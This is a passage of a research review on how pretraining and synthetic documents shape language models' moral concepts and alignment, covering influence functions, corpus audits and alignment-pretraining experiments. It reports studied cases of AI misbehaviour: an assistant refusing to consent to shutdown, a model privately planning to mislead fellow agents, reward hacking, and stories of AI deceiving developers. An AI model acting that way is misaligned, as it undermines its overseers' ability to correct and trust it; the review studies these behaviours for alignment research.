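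1. Subtract the document's counts from the table.
2. For each word on the WEAT lists that appears in the document, use its block of H to estimate its new vector.
3. Calculate the WEAT effect size with the new vectors.
4. Subtract this from the original effect size to get the document's contribution.

They applied this to about 1.4 million *New York Times* articles and to 29,000 articles from Simple English Wikipedia. One test measured whether science words were closer to male words than arts words were. The other compared words for musical instruments and weapons with pleasant and unpleasant words.

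Scores vary more between training runs than one document can change them, so Brunet and colleagues could not check the estimate for a single document by retraining. Instead, they removed sets of 10 to 10,000 documents that they expected to have the largest effects, and retrained the vectors five times on each edited corpus. For both tests on both corpora, the predicted effect sizes accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the actual effect sizes. Removing the documents changed the score significantly for 38 of the 40 targeted sets, compared with 2 of 36 random sets.

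The 98% figure somewhat overstates the accuracy of the estimates. Half of the targeted deletions should raise the score and half should lower it, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain, and the estimates were too small when a deletion reversed the association. The result is still strong evidence that the editing claim holds for word vectors, because the researchers forecast the effect of each edit from the change in counts and the existing vectors, and the retrained vectors largely matched the forecasts.

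They also tried a simpler forecast, which calculated each document's effect on the WEAT score directly from PMI, without the vectors and with negative PMI values set to zero. The table shows how the science and arts score on Wikipedia changed when they removed the documents each method ranked highest. A fall of more than 100% means the association reversed.

| Documents removed | Ranked by PMI | Ranked by influence |
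|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4% | −40% |
| 30 | −23% | −57% |
| 100 | −50% | −147% |
| 300 | −67% | −187% |

Indirect links probably explain much of the difference. Some of the most influential newspaper articles contained none of the science or arts words on the lists, only synonyms for them alongside male or female words.

A human reader could see why most of the influential articles had the effect they did. An article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy weakened the association between men and science, and obituaries of male astronomers strengthened it. Astronomy was prominent among these articles because "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words on their word lists, and a few documents can change a rare word's vector considerably. Removing 1,000 articles, or 0.07% of the corpus, was enough to reverse the association.

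This result need not contradict the theorems that limit how much a small edit can change a table's main patterns. The WEAT score averages over short word lists, so it can change a lot when two rare words move, even if the general relationship between gender and science stays much the same. A test of virtue and vice would have the same weakness if it included a word as rare as "perfidious". Developers could then delete a few hundred documents and improve the score while changing very little else.

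### Scaling up to language models

For a language model, H has a row and a column for every parameter, so nobody can calculate it in full. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses a method called EK-FAC to approximate each layer's part of H from two much smaller tables. One describes the layer's inputs and the other describes the gradients at its output. This made it possible to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

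In one of their examples, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short phrases with the assistant's answer but had little to do with it. One was about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages shared few words with the answer but had a similar theme, including a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay and a story about a man close to death in a desert. If moral attitudes also come from stories with a common theme, a search for moral words would miss many of their sources.

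Grosse and colleagues also found that a passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order. Co-occurrence counts would be the same in either order if the counting window covered both phrases.

These results are estimates, and earlier research had found that influence functions for neural networks often fail to match the results of actual retraining. Grosse and colleagues checked their approximation against a narrower calculation about small changes near the trained parameters, rather than against retraining. They expected the method to miss large reorganizations of a model's representations, which someone studying the geometry of moral concepts would want to predict. They also searched only a fraction of the training text.

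Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining in *Under the Influence* to test whether influential examples are relevant to the output they supposedly influence. They trained small models similar to GPT-2 on up to 5.6 billion tokens and compared three approximations, using grammatical patterns and facts as targets. On average the influential examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the target pattern or fact. Similarly, a document that strongly influences how a model encodes loyalty might not be about loyalty.

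### From one component to a moral direction

Grosse and colleagues traced whole answers back to training documents. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) did the same for single components. They let f measure how well a component does its job and limited the calculation to that component's parameters. They mainly studied the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "Miles Davis" appeared earlier in a text and "Miles" appears again, an induction head makes "Davis" more likely.

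They ranked about a million training samples by influence for Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, using samples from the stretch of training in which these heads develop. They then retrained the models with the most influential samples, up to 10% of the total, either removed or duplicated. Removing these samples delayed the heads' development and duplicating them sped it up, while doing the same with random samples had little effect. The influential samples were often repetitive code, mathematical markup or meaningless strings, which a search for text about copying would have missed.

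The heads eventually reached similar strength whichever samples the researchers removed or duplicated. They also continued to develop when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples during this stretch. The top samples therefore mainly affected how quickly the heads developed, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads depend on the training text as a whole. A general contrast between good and bad, which runs through most writing, may be just as hard to remove by deleting the highest-scoring documents.

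Chen and colleagues also traced two features from a sparse autoencoder, but one responded to mathematical markup and the other to line breaks. *Concept Influence* (2026) is closer to tracing values. It traces behaviour to training data by combining influence functions with concept directions, including "persona vectors" for traits such as being evil. The related work it describes concerns fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, so it does not show where a moral concept in a base model comes from. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compared influence scores with positions along a concept direction, but that direction separated answerable from unanswerable questions.

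Nobody appears to have traced a direction for care, fairness or another moral foundation to pretraining documents. The formula would allow it, because the directions that Yu and colleagues found in base models vary smoothly with the parameters. A researcher could let f be the gap between care scenarios and neutral ones along the care direction. But if the direction stayed fixed during the calculation, the scores would miss documents that turn the direction instead of widening the gap. Using the cosine between two freshly computed directions as f would catch those documents. Either way, the researcher would have to retrain without the highest-scoring documents and keep training long enough to see whether the difference lasts.

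### Wikipedia edits about animal welfare

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to articles about companies, politicians and related subjects. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) used attribution to test whether 125 of the group's edits affect language models. The researchers work with animal-welfare organizations, and one of them is a member of the Pro-Animal Wikipedians.

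The first method compares each document's gradient with a question's gradient. The test used Llama 3.1 8B to rank 36 sections on animal welfare and 36 other sections from the same articles. For questions about animal welfare, 68% of the five highest-ranked sections were about animal welfare. For general questions about the same companies and people, the figure was 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance. This is weak evidence of influence, because text about cage-free eggs should resemble a question about cage-free eggs whether or not it changed the model.

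The second method, MAGIC, traces each document's effect back through every training step. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 118 edited sections and 118 random pieces of Wikipedia. In all five runs, the ten most influential documents for questions about animal welfare were all edited sections, compared with four to six of the top ten for general questions. Sections with specific dates and commitments, such as a restaurant chain's promise to stop using eggs from caged hens, most consistently ranked near the top.

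They also fine-tuned one model on the edited sections and another on the random ones, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On animal-welfare text, perplexity was 11.9 before fine-tuning, 8.4 after training on the edited sections and 12.4 after training on the random ones. Training on the edits helped the model predict similar text, but the study had no comparison with animal-welfare text by other writers, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from these edits and how much from the topic. They also did not test whether the model's answers became kinder to animals.

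Brazilek and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the edits have already shaped the most advanced models. They argue that developers give Wikipedia extra weight and repeat it, so the effect should be only two to five times smaller than in their experiment. This estimate leaves out the largest difference, which is the edited sections' share of the training data. They were half of the documents in the fine-tuning experiment. If each section had 1,000 tokens and a developer used it nine times, all 118 sections would make up about one part in 14 million of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The edits may have some effect at that scale, but this experiment cannot measure it.

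A follow-up, *Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and Dunn, 2026), found further problems with both MAGIC and perplexity. It used MAGIC on pairs of passages that differed in one feature of style, such as moral vocabulary. With more pairs, the effects shrank towards zero and the largest changed sign. Moral vocabulary had seemed to matter when measured by perplexity, but the difference almost disappeared once both passages in a pair shared most of their animal-welfare words. The model had learned the words rather than the attitude, which may also explain the lower perplexity in the Wikipedia study.

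### Matching answers to training text

OLMoTrace searches an index of a model's training text for exact phrases from the model's answer. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) used it to trace 26,382 English answers in which OLMo-2-32B judged moral dilemmas and explained its reasoning.

Of the retrieved documents, 96.4% came from pretraining, 0.8% from midtraining (a shorter stage on selected documents) and 2.8% from post-training. More than 90% came from a single collection of web pages. Pretraining accounts for most of the text the model saw, so almost any phrase would be more likely to match there. The 96.4% therefore doesn't show that the model's moral reasoning comes almost entirely from pretraining. To interpret it, we would need the corresponding figure for answers about other subjects, such as cookery or car repair.

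Farid and colleagues also state that the matches do not show which documents produced a judgement. A person's essay about the same dilemma would probably contain phrases from the corpus too, even though it wasn't written from the corpus. The model might have learned a common phrase from any of thousands of documents, or assembled it from its parts. The documents that shaped an answer may also share no phrases with it, as the passages about Hal and the desert suggest.

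Only about 3.1% of the tokens in the English answers were in passages that matched the training text, and the share was nearly the same for correct and incorrect judgements. The researchers take this as a sign that the model forms general moral ideas from varied sources instead of reproducing memorized text. The low overlap is evidence against word-for-word copying, but the model could still be repeating familiar arguments in new words.

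The matches are more informative about differences between languages. For English, Chinese and Spanish answers, between 85% and 97% of the retrieved web pages with available addresses were in the same language as the answer. The model's explanations still followed broadly similar steps in all six languages studied. Pages in different languages may therefore lead to similar reasoning, but the model could also have learned that reasoning mainly from English and expressed it in local phrases.

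### Auditing the opinions in a corpus

A corpus audit describes a training dataset as a whole rather than identifying individual documents. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev et al., 2025) sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six datasets used to train OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and a rule settled their disagreements.

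About 5% of the pretraining documents had a political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 to 1 and 2.55 to 1 in the pretraining data, and by 4.5 to 1 and 6.3 to 1 in two post-training datasets for OLMo. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

The researchers then measured the corpus's stance on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the corpus's stance is (S − O)/(S + O). For example, with 300 documents in favour and 100 against, the stance is 0.5. To measure the models' stances, they used 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. They put each statement to a model 2,160 times, varying the wording and instructions, to see how consistently it agreed.

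Across the eight issues, the correlation between a model's stance and that of its training data averaged 0.88. It was 0.92 for the OLMo base model and its main pretraining corpus, and rose only to 0.96 after the first stage of post-training. Pythia was the exception: its correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because it gave many invalid answers. The OLMo results suggest that a model's political stance largely forms before post-training, much as Yu and colleagues found for moral directions.

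However, the correlations do not show that each model learned its stance from its own corpus, because the pretraining corpora also correlated with one another, at 0.96 on average. If a model correlates at 0.92 with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with another, the model must correlate at 0.77 or more with the other corpus, even though it never trained on it. A better test would need corpora that express different opinions. Ceron and colleagues chose models whose training data did not overlap, but the opinions in the data were still much the same. They describe their result as an association and do not claim that changing the corpus would change the model in proportion.

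An audit of training documents can record whether an article supports or opposes strict border controls, which word counts mostly lose. Researchers could audit moral content the same way, for example by counting how many documents condemn, excuse or praise a betrayal. If these figures predicted a model's moral judgements better than counts of which words appear together, the word counts would be missing information about who approves of what.

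### Judging attribution by its use

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue without new experiments that attribution is valuable insofar as it improves decisions about pretraining data. They reason that a ranking of documents is useful only for the training run that produced it, but developers who know what property explains the ranking can apply that knowledge to new text. For instance, a developer who learned that first-person accounts of being cheated teach fairness could look for such accounts in any corpus.

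The documents that have influenced a model most may be the wrong ones to add next. The model may already have learned what they contain, while other documents may become useful only after it has learned something else. Matlin and colleagues therefore require separate evidence for claims about which documents influenced a model, why they did, and whether changing the data would help. A successful change does not prove that the reason for making it was right.

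Zachary Coalson and colleagues used influence functions to trace toxic language in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters back to its training documents. Leaving out the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Leaving out half reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. Toxic passages contributed to the document scores, but so did common function words and isolated odd words in harmless text.

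Coalson and colleagues then scored individual tokens and subtracted the influence of non-toxic examples. During pretraining, they penalized only dense clusters of high-scoring tokens, about 2% of the total. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level in models with up to 1 billion parameters, while fluency stayed within the range of the comparison models. Penalizing tokens chosen with the small model also reduced toxicity in the larger ones, but only on the same corpus. Moral content may also need to be scored in units smaller than a document, since a novel can contain both a cruel speech and the chapter that condemns it.

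Matlin and colleagues propose a test that their position could fail. On a new corpus, criteria derived from attribution must beat ways of choosing data that need less compute, when both get the same total compute, including what attribution uses. Chen and colleagues needed 384 GPU hours to trace a component in OLMo-2-7B, whereas calculating word vectors from M* takes only minutes. For values, a forecast from word counts would therefore be a natural method to compare with attribution. In the closest existing comparison, Brunet and colleagues found influence functions more effective than PMI, but they did not give the two methods equal compute.

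## Training on documents written to teach values

Developers can add new text to the training data instead of editing existing text. Researchers have used language models to write thousands or even millions of documents that promote a value, then trained other models on them. Because the researchers choose both the topic and the message, these documents make it easier to separate the effects of word association from the effects of what the text states.

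Suppose that in one set of stories an AI system considers deceiving its developers and decides against it, and in another set it goes ahead. Both sets put "AI" near "deceive" and "developers". On a pure co-occurrence account, in which a model learns only which words appear near each other, the two sets should have similar effects. It also shouldn't matter whether a sentence affirms or denies a claim, or when in training the model encounters it.

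### Stories about AI systems

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models from scratch that differed only in their text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The first used this text unaltered. For the second, a filter removed most discussion of AI by discarding about 9% of the pretraining data. The third and fourth used the unaltered text plus synthetic news articles, research papers and science fiction in which AI systems behave badly (third model) or well (fourth model). These documents made up about 1% of the tokens.

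Each of the test's 4,174 questions describes a situation and offers an aligned action, meaning one that fits what the developers intend, and a misaligned one. For example, an AI that is designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' specification or to its own preferences. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents of each kind about similar situations. They wrote no documents for the other 1,503. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

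| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The stories of aligned AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions without matching documents. This result is hard to explain by co-occurrence alone. Every document also explains why the AI avoided the other option, so both sets of stories mention both actions, yet only the stories of aligned AI made the model choose the aligned action more often. The test is not clean, however, because these stories may well use words such as "honest" and "transparent" more often, in which case a full table of word counts might still differ between the two sets.

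The evidence that negative stories make a model worse is weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, so a rise from 45% to 51% could mean the model's choices became more random rather than more hostile. The negative stories had no effect on the questions without matching documents. The filtering result is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion, so we can't tell which part of the removed text was responsible.

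All four models then went through the same post-training, which included about 150,000 examples of safe behaviour. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the positive stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unaltered text. The model trained with the negative stories also ended up less misaligned than the one trained on unaltered text, much as adding toxic text made later detoxification more effective.

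Developers may not need to train a new model from scratch to use such documents. Tice and colleagues added positive documents only in the last 1% of base-model training and found a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the documents appeared throughout. Adding them late used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

With the positive documents, the average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to 45%, or to 47% when the documents came late in training. The score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of these differences could be chance.

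### Documents or model answers

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether documents teach a value better than examples of good answers. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 synthetic reports and policy papers that favour animal welfare, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

They designed the documents around word association, creating what they call "statistical co-occurrence between compassion and positive outcomes". The reports repeat phrases such as "welfare considerations" and "optimal outcomes" across dozens of fields and present concern for animals as part of competent work, but never tell the reader to care about animals.

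A language model graded both models' answers to 26 questions about animals, checking for example whether an answer considers the animals' interests or offers a less harmful alternative. The model trained on documents scored 76.8% and the one trained on answers 40.4%. The comparison is seriously flawed as evidence for co-occurrence, because the first model learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second from 0.19 million, about 27 times fewer. The documents were much longer, and the second model learned only from the answers, not the questions. The grading could also favour the model trained on documents, because a model that habitually mentions animal welfare will pass several of the checks even if it gives the animals' interests no weight.

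The advantage faded quickly. After 2,500 examples of ordinary instruction-following, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The second model's score rose even though the extra examples were not about animals, so the test must partly measure skill at answering questions.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their effect faded, while that of Tice and colleagues lasted, because their own training started from a model that was already an assistant. But when they started from a base model in another experiment, training on ordinary instruction data also greatly reduced compassion scores. The amount of text may explain the difference better. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used a few million tokens of documents, while even the late version of *Alignment Pretraining* used about 500 million.

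The documents never mention compassion for people, but models trained on them also showed more of it than models trained on documents about urban density. The difference persisted after later instruction training. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) tries to predict this kind of spillover.

### Values from the start of training

The experiments described so far used documents about how AI systems or institutions behave. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instead added first-person comments from the future assistant to ordinary web pages. They chose about 10% of their documents, half of them harmful and half harmless by number of tokens. At a random point in each, they inserted a special marker for the assistant, followed by a comment on the preceding text in light of a written list of principles, called a constitution.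 The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

They trained three models, each with 3 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. The training data included the comments from the beginning for one model, only in the final stage of pretraining for another, and not at all for the third. They then gave all three models identical post-training on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant expressed the same principles.

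One test used moral dilemmas that the training never addressed. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that a trial of a life-saving drug used fabricated results, and it can report this or hide it so that patients keep the drug. The model with early comments chose risky options, such as deception, about 18 percentage points less often than the model without comments and 19 points less often than the model with late comments. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, whereas the other two models favoured learning and creativity.

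The difference between early and late comments is a problem for any forecast based on counts alone. Minder and colleagues trained both models to predict exactly the same tokens, so the co-occurrence table for that text would be the same for both. The timing differed, and the late model also processed the annotated documents a second time, as context for the comments. With one training run per model, chance could account for some of the gap, but 19 points is a lot. In smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, the gap was only about 4 points.

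Late comments, however, protected at least as well as early ones against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. This may help explain why late documents worked so well for Tice and colleagues, whose test situations closely resembled their documents. Late training may be enough for familiar kinds of request, while handling unfamiliar dilemmas may depend on values that appeared in many contexts during training.

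A further comparison, in the smaller models, varied the comments. On questions about the constitution, models trained with third-person comments or plain summaries of the document did little better than models trained without comments. A third-person comment can contain nearly the same moral vocabulary as a first-person one, so if co-occurrence alone explained the benefit, both should help nearly equally. Who is speaking seems to matter, perhaps because the model has to connect the principles with the assistant it will later become.

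Post-training also has to make that connection. When the researchers replaced the matching conversations with ordinary answers to the same prompts, most of the benefit on the dilemmas disappeared. But some of what the model had learned in pretraining showed up in its answers even without post-training examples. The researchers removed every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution and then asked questions to which it applied. The model with early comments still cited that article, at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the model without comments never cited it.

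### The same scenes in different language

These experiments change the topic, the message and the amount of text at the same time. Brazilek and Dunn kept the scene fixed and varied the language. Because attribution and perplexity had proved unreliable, they designed a test of 50 questions about animals, each with two possible answers. Both answers acknowledge the animals' welfare in almost the same words, but only one concludes in the animals' favour.

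The training passages came in pairs about the same scene, such as an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft. One passage in each pair had a particular feature of style and the other lacked it. There were ten features, with 100 pairs for each. For each feature, Brazilek and Dunn trained Llama 3.2 1B on the 100 passages with the feature and, separately, on the 100 without it. They did the same with the larger Mistral 7B and repeated everything five times.

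They scored each model by subtracting the other answer's average log-probability per token from the pro-animal answer's. Before this training, Llama scored 0.77, so on average it gave each token of the pro-animal answer about 2.2 times the probability it gave each token of the other answer. The table shows how much higher the score was after training on the version with the feature. Asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant.

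| Feature | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty ("conclusively confirmed") | 0.192 | 0.013* |
| Moral vocabulary ("cruelty") | 0.174 | 0.073 |
| Emotion words ("frightened") | 0.171 | 0.043* |
| Evaluation ("admirable") | 0.164 | 0.039* |
| Story form | 0.162 | 0.029 |
| Severe harm | 0.103 | 0.110 |
| Present events instead of past ones | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| First person | 0.003* | not significant |
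| Sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging ("possibly") | −0.142 | −0.095 |

A co-occurrence account predicts the result for moral vocabulary, because passages that use this vocabulary put "cruelty" near "animals". An account based on stated content also predicts it, because those passages take a position too. The result does not distinguish between the two accounts, because the vocabulary matches only in the test answers, not in the training passages.

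Hedging is a more informative test because it barely changes the words near "animal". "There appears to be an animal trapped" differs from "There is an animal trapped" by only a few words, which are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Based on counts of nearby words alone, hedging should have almost no effect, yet it weakened both models' preference for the pro-animal answer. Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position when the text asserts one.

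The researchers' own examples make this conclusion doubtful. Passages in which sensors "conclusively" confirm that an animal is trapped, and passages that praise a crew member's competence, raised the score in Llama even though neither kind takes a moral position. The effect could instead come from style. The researchers acknowledge that the pro-animal answers tend to be more direct and that the others contain more concessions. Training on confident sentences may simply make confident answers more likely.

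Most of the training also weakened the original preference. Only four of Llama's 20 sets of passages made it more favourable to animals. For the other features, a positive number in the table means that one version weakened the preference less than the other.

### Bad luck and bad intentions

Documents about a vice are usually unpleasant to read, so a model might pick up their gloomy tone instead of their claims. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested this in *Social Priors* with documents about people who use AI assistants. They wrote four versions of each document with the same task, setting and outline, but varied why people mostly use AI: to help others, to exploit others, to get ahead by legitimate means, or simply to finish the task. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an assistant model, on about 12,000 documents of each kind.

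The model trained on the exploitative version attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. The researchers also had it play a trust game, in which it could send part of $10 to another player. The game tripled whatever the model sent, and the other player could return some of the tripled amount. The model sent an average of 8 cents to a person with a record of keeping the money, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return.

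To separate tone from content, Kumar and colleagues wrote two more corpora, one about good luck and one about bad luck. In one bad-luck document, a late frost destroys an orchard's blossom and nobody is to blame. On a scale from −2 to 2, a language model rated the tone of sampled bad-luck documents at −1.69 on average and that of sampled good-luck documents at 1.63. If only tone mattered, the bad-luck documents should have made the model suspicious too.

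The model trained on the bad-luck documents was no more likely than the original to agree that people use AI to exploit others. It described users' motives as manipulative 4% of the time, compared with 36% for the model trained on the exploitative version. But tone did have some effect. When it had no record of the other player's behaviour, the bad-luck model sent $2.50, less than the original ($3.50) and even the suspicious model ($4.10). It also gave less when the other player could return nothing, so it seems to have become less generous overall rather than less trusting. The researchers trained only one Qwen model on each of these two corpora, compared with three on each of the main ones.

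Tone may also have contributed to their most dramatic result. Five agents shared a simulated lake and had to avoid overfishing it for 12 months. Five copies of the original model always succeeded, but when one suspicious model joined four of them, all 15 groups failed. The suspicious model privately planned to mislead the others in every run. The models trained on good and bad luck could not play the game properly, so they could not serve as a control for tone.

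The controls rule out valence as the main cause of the suspicion, but not word association. The exploitative documents put "users" near "mislead" and "manipulate", and the bad-luck documents do not, so co-occurrence counts would predict both the suspicion and its absence in the controls. Testing whether the association or the assertion causes the suspicion would require a corpus that mentions exploitation by users just as often but denies that it happens.

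### Documents that deny a claim

Counts of how often words appear together do not record what "not" negates. So if models learn only from these counts, a model trained on denials of a claim should come to accept the claim. If models learn what documents assert, that model should reject the claim.

According to Kumar and colleagues, *Negation Neglect* (Harry Mayne and colleagues, 2026) found that models can adopt claims even when the training documents mark them as false. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work more cautiously, as an example of models learning imperfectly from documents with negations. This is the result that most favours the co-occurrence account. If it extends to moral claims, a thousand documents explaining that users are not manipulative could make a model more suspicious of them. Kumar and colleagues give the finding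 as one reason they stated the claims in all their documents affirmatively.

However, models that neglect negation during training may still process it correctly in a sentence they are given. Kumar and colleagues found a direction in the original Qwen model that separates true from false statements about cities and translations. After training, each model's hidden states for its own corpus's claims about users were further towards "true" along this direction than those for the competing claims. The researchers report that this result holds when the claims are negated. A model that had only learned to associate "users" with "exploit" should treat a claim and its denial alike.

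The stories of aligned AI show that documents can mention bad conduct without teaching it. In many of them, the AI considers a misaligned action before rejecting it. But the stories also describe what the AI does instead, rather than only saying that it doesn't deceive anyone. This suggests writing "the assistant told her the truth" instead of "the assistant did not lie", though nobody seems to have directly compared how well the two teach values.

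### Tests further from the documents

*Alignment Pretraining* succeeded partly because its test asks about situations much like those in the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents using three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. One copy trained on about 340 million tokens of stories about aligned AI, another on a similar amount about misaligned AI, and the third on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics, code and other subjects, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. None of them had safety training.

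On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than before. On most tests of conversation, the two sets of stories had similar effects. Both copies did at least as well as the third model. On a benchmark about concern for human well-being, the stories of misaligned AI helped more than those of aligned AI. On tests of the models as agents carrying out tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

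The conversation results are close to what a pure co-occurrence account predicts, because both sets of stories link AI with honesty, deception and oversight. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment more prominent to the model, however the stories ended. A story's ending may therefore matter in situations like the one it describes, while only its topic may matter in less similar situations. Reinforcement learning could also have overwhelmed an initial difference between the effects of the two sets of stories.

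*Social Priors* provides another sign that the stories of misaligned AI do limited harm. Qwen scored about 85 out of 100 on an alignment test after Kumar and colleagues trained it on these stories, while the model trained on documents about exploitative users scored 23.

Other documents have had broader effects. Baines and colleagues report that in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude improved the company's models on agentic tests outside the training data, and that the effects could last through reinforcement learning. This may be because a statement of principles applies to more situations than a set of stories does, but it may also be because the two companies' models and the rest of their training differ.

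### Later training that disagrees

Post-training examples often fit more than one motive. If an assistant always recommends the cheapest honest supplier, it could be acting from honesty or from thrift. Developers hope that the documents a model trains on earlier will determine which motive it learns.

Baines and colleagues tested whether such documents determine how a model interprets ambiguous examples, using an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading ships. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter with egalitarian rules, and another describes dispatchers who maximize profit. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of one set or the other, then trained it on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice. When the motives conflicted in later tests, the model midtrained on the charter documents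 followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model midtrained on the profit documents chose profit 92% of the time.

The effect was fragile, however. When 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) favoured the opposite motive, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit only 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter model's answers still described the rules correctly and favoured them over profit about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would not have noticed the change.

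Persistence therefore depends less on the number of documents than on whether later examples agree with them. Similarly, in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the benefit on dilemmas required matching conversations. Later training on chemistry lessons also weakened the model's values, though the model with early comments kept its lead. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples, about 5% of the number of chemistry examples, largely restored those values.

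Documents may also have to overcome associations that a model already has. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards by exploiting flaws in its tests instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned in unrelated ways, perhaps because they associate cheating with bad character. To try to break this association, the researchers added documents that present reward hacking as acceptable. The models described it more favourably, but still became broadly misaligned after learning to hack. Telling the model during the later training that hacking was acceptable did prevent the misalignment.

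Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can steer later learning predictably when they add a new association, but do not easily override an existing one. This is roughly what we would expect from word counts. A trading charter in an invented world has no earlier counts for new documents to outweigh, whereas links between cheating and dishonesty appear throughout most of the corpus, so a small set of new documents hardly changes the average.

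### Rules described but never shown

Developers cannot demonstrate good behaviour in every situation, so they need documents to teach rules that the later examples leave out. Baines and colleagues tested whether documents can do this by demonstrating only five of the charter's seven clauses in the examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed the two missing clauses 53% of the time after midtraining on the charter and 19% without it. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, followed them 37% of the time with midtraining and 26% without. Both models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without the documents.

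Even this modest benefit came partly from worked examples. When the researchers replaced documents showing the two clauses in use with the same amount of text that only described them, the benefit shrank for both models. In a second invented setting, a fictional version of the programming language Python, training on examples of some rules made models follow the rules that had no examples less and less.

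Word counts partly explain what a model learns from a document written to teach values. For example, one clause in a charter gives a job to the qualified crew with the fewest jobs that year and breaks ties by how long each crew has waited. Word counts can link "charter" with "fair", "crew" and "waiting", but they do not record that the number of jobs is compared before waiting time. A worked example shows the comparisons made in that order.

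The effect of midtraining also depends on the type of training that comes later. After supervised training, a Gemma 4 26B model midtrained on the charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than a control model. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous task without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. When the model did reason in writing, it often discussed the charter and sometimes quoted phrases it could have learned only from the documents, but it still chose the cheaper crew.

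## Whether the geometry predicts behaviour

A developer who shapes a model's moral concepts through its training text might change the concepts without changing the model's decisions. Similarly, after reinforcement learning, a model could quote the trading charter and still choose the cheaper crew. Evidence about this risk comes from programs built on word vectors, from steering, from comparisons of base models with assistants, and from models trained to follow a single value.

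### Association scores and biased programs

Many researchers have tried to make language programs fairer by lowering the WEAT scores of their word vectors. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether lower scores go with fairer programs, using two kinds of program. One works out whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming". It is biased if it correctly picks the farmer more often when the pronoun is "he" than when it is "she". The other detects hate speech, and is biased if it works better for tweets aimed at one group than for tweets aimed at another.

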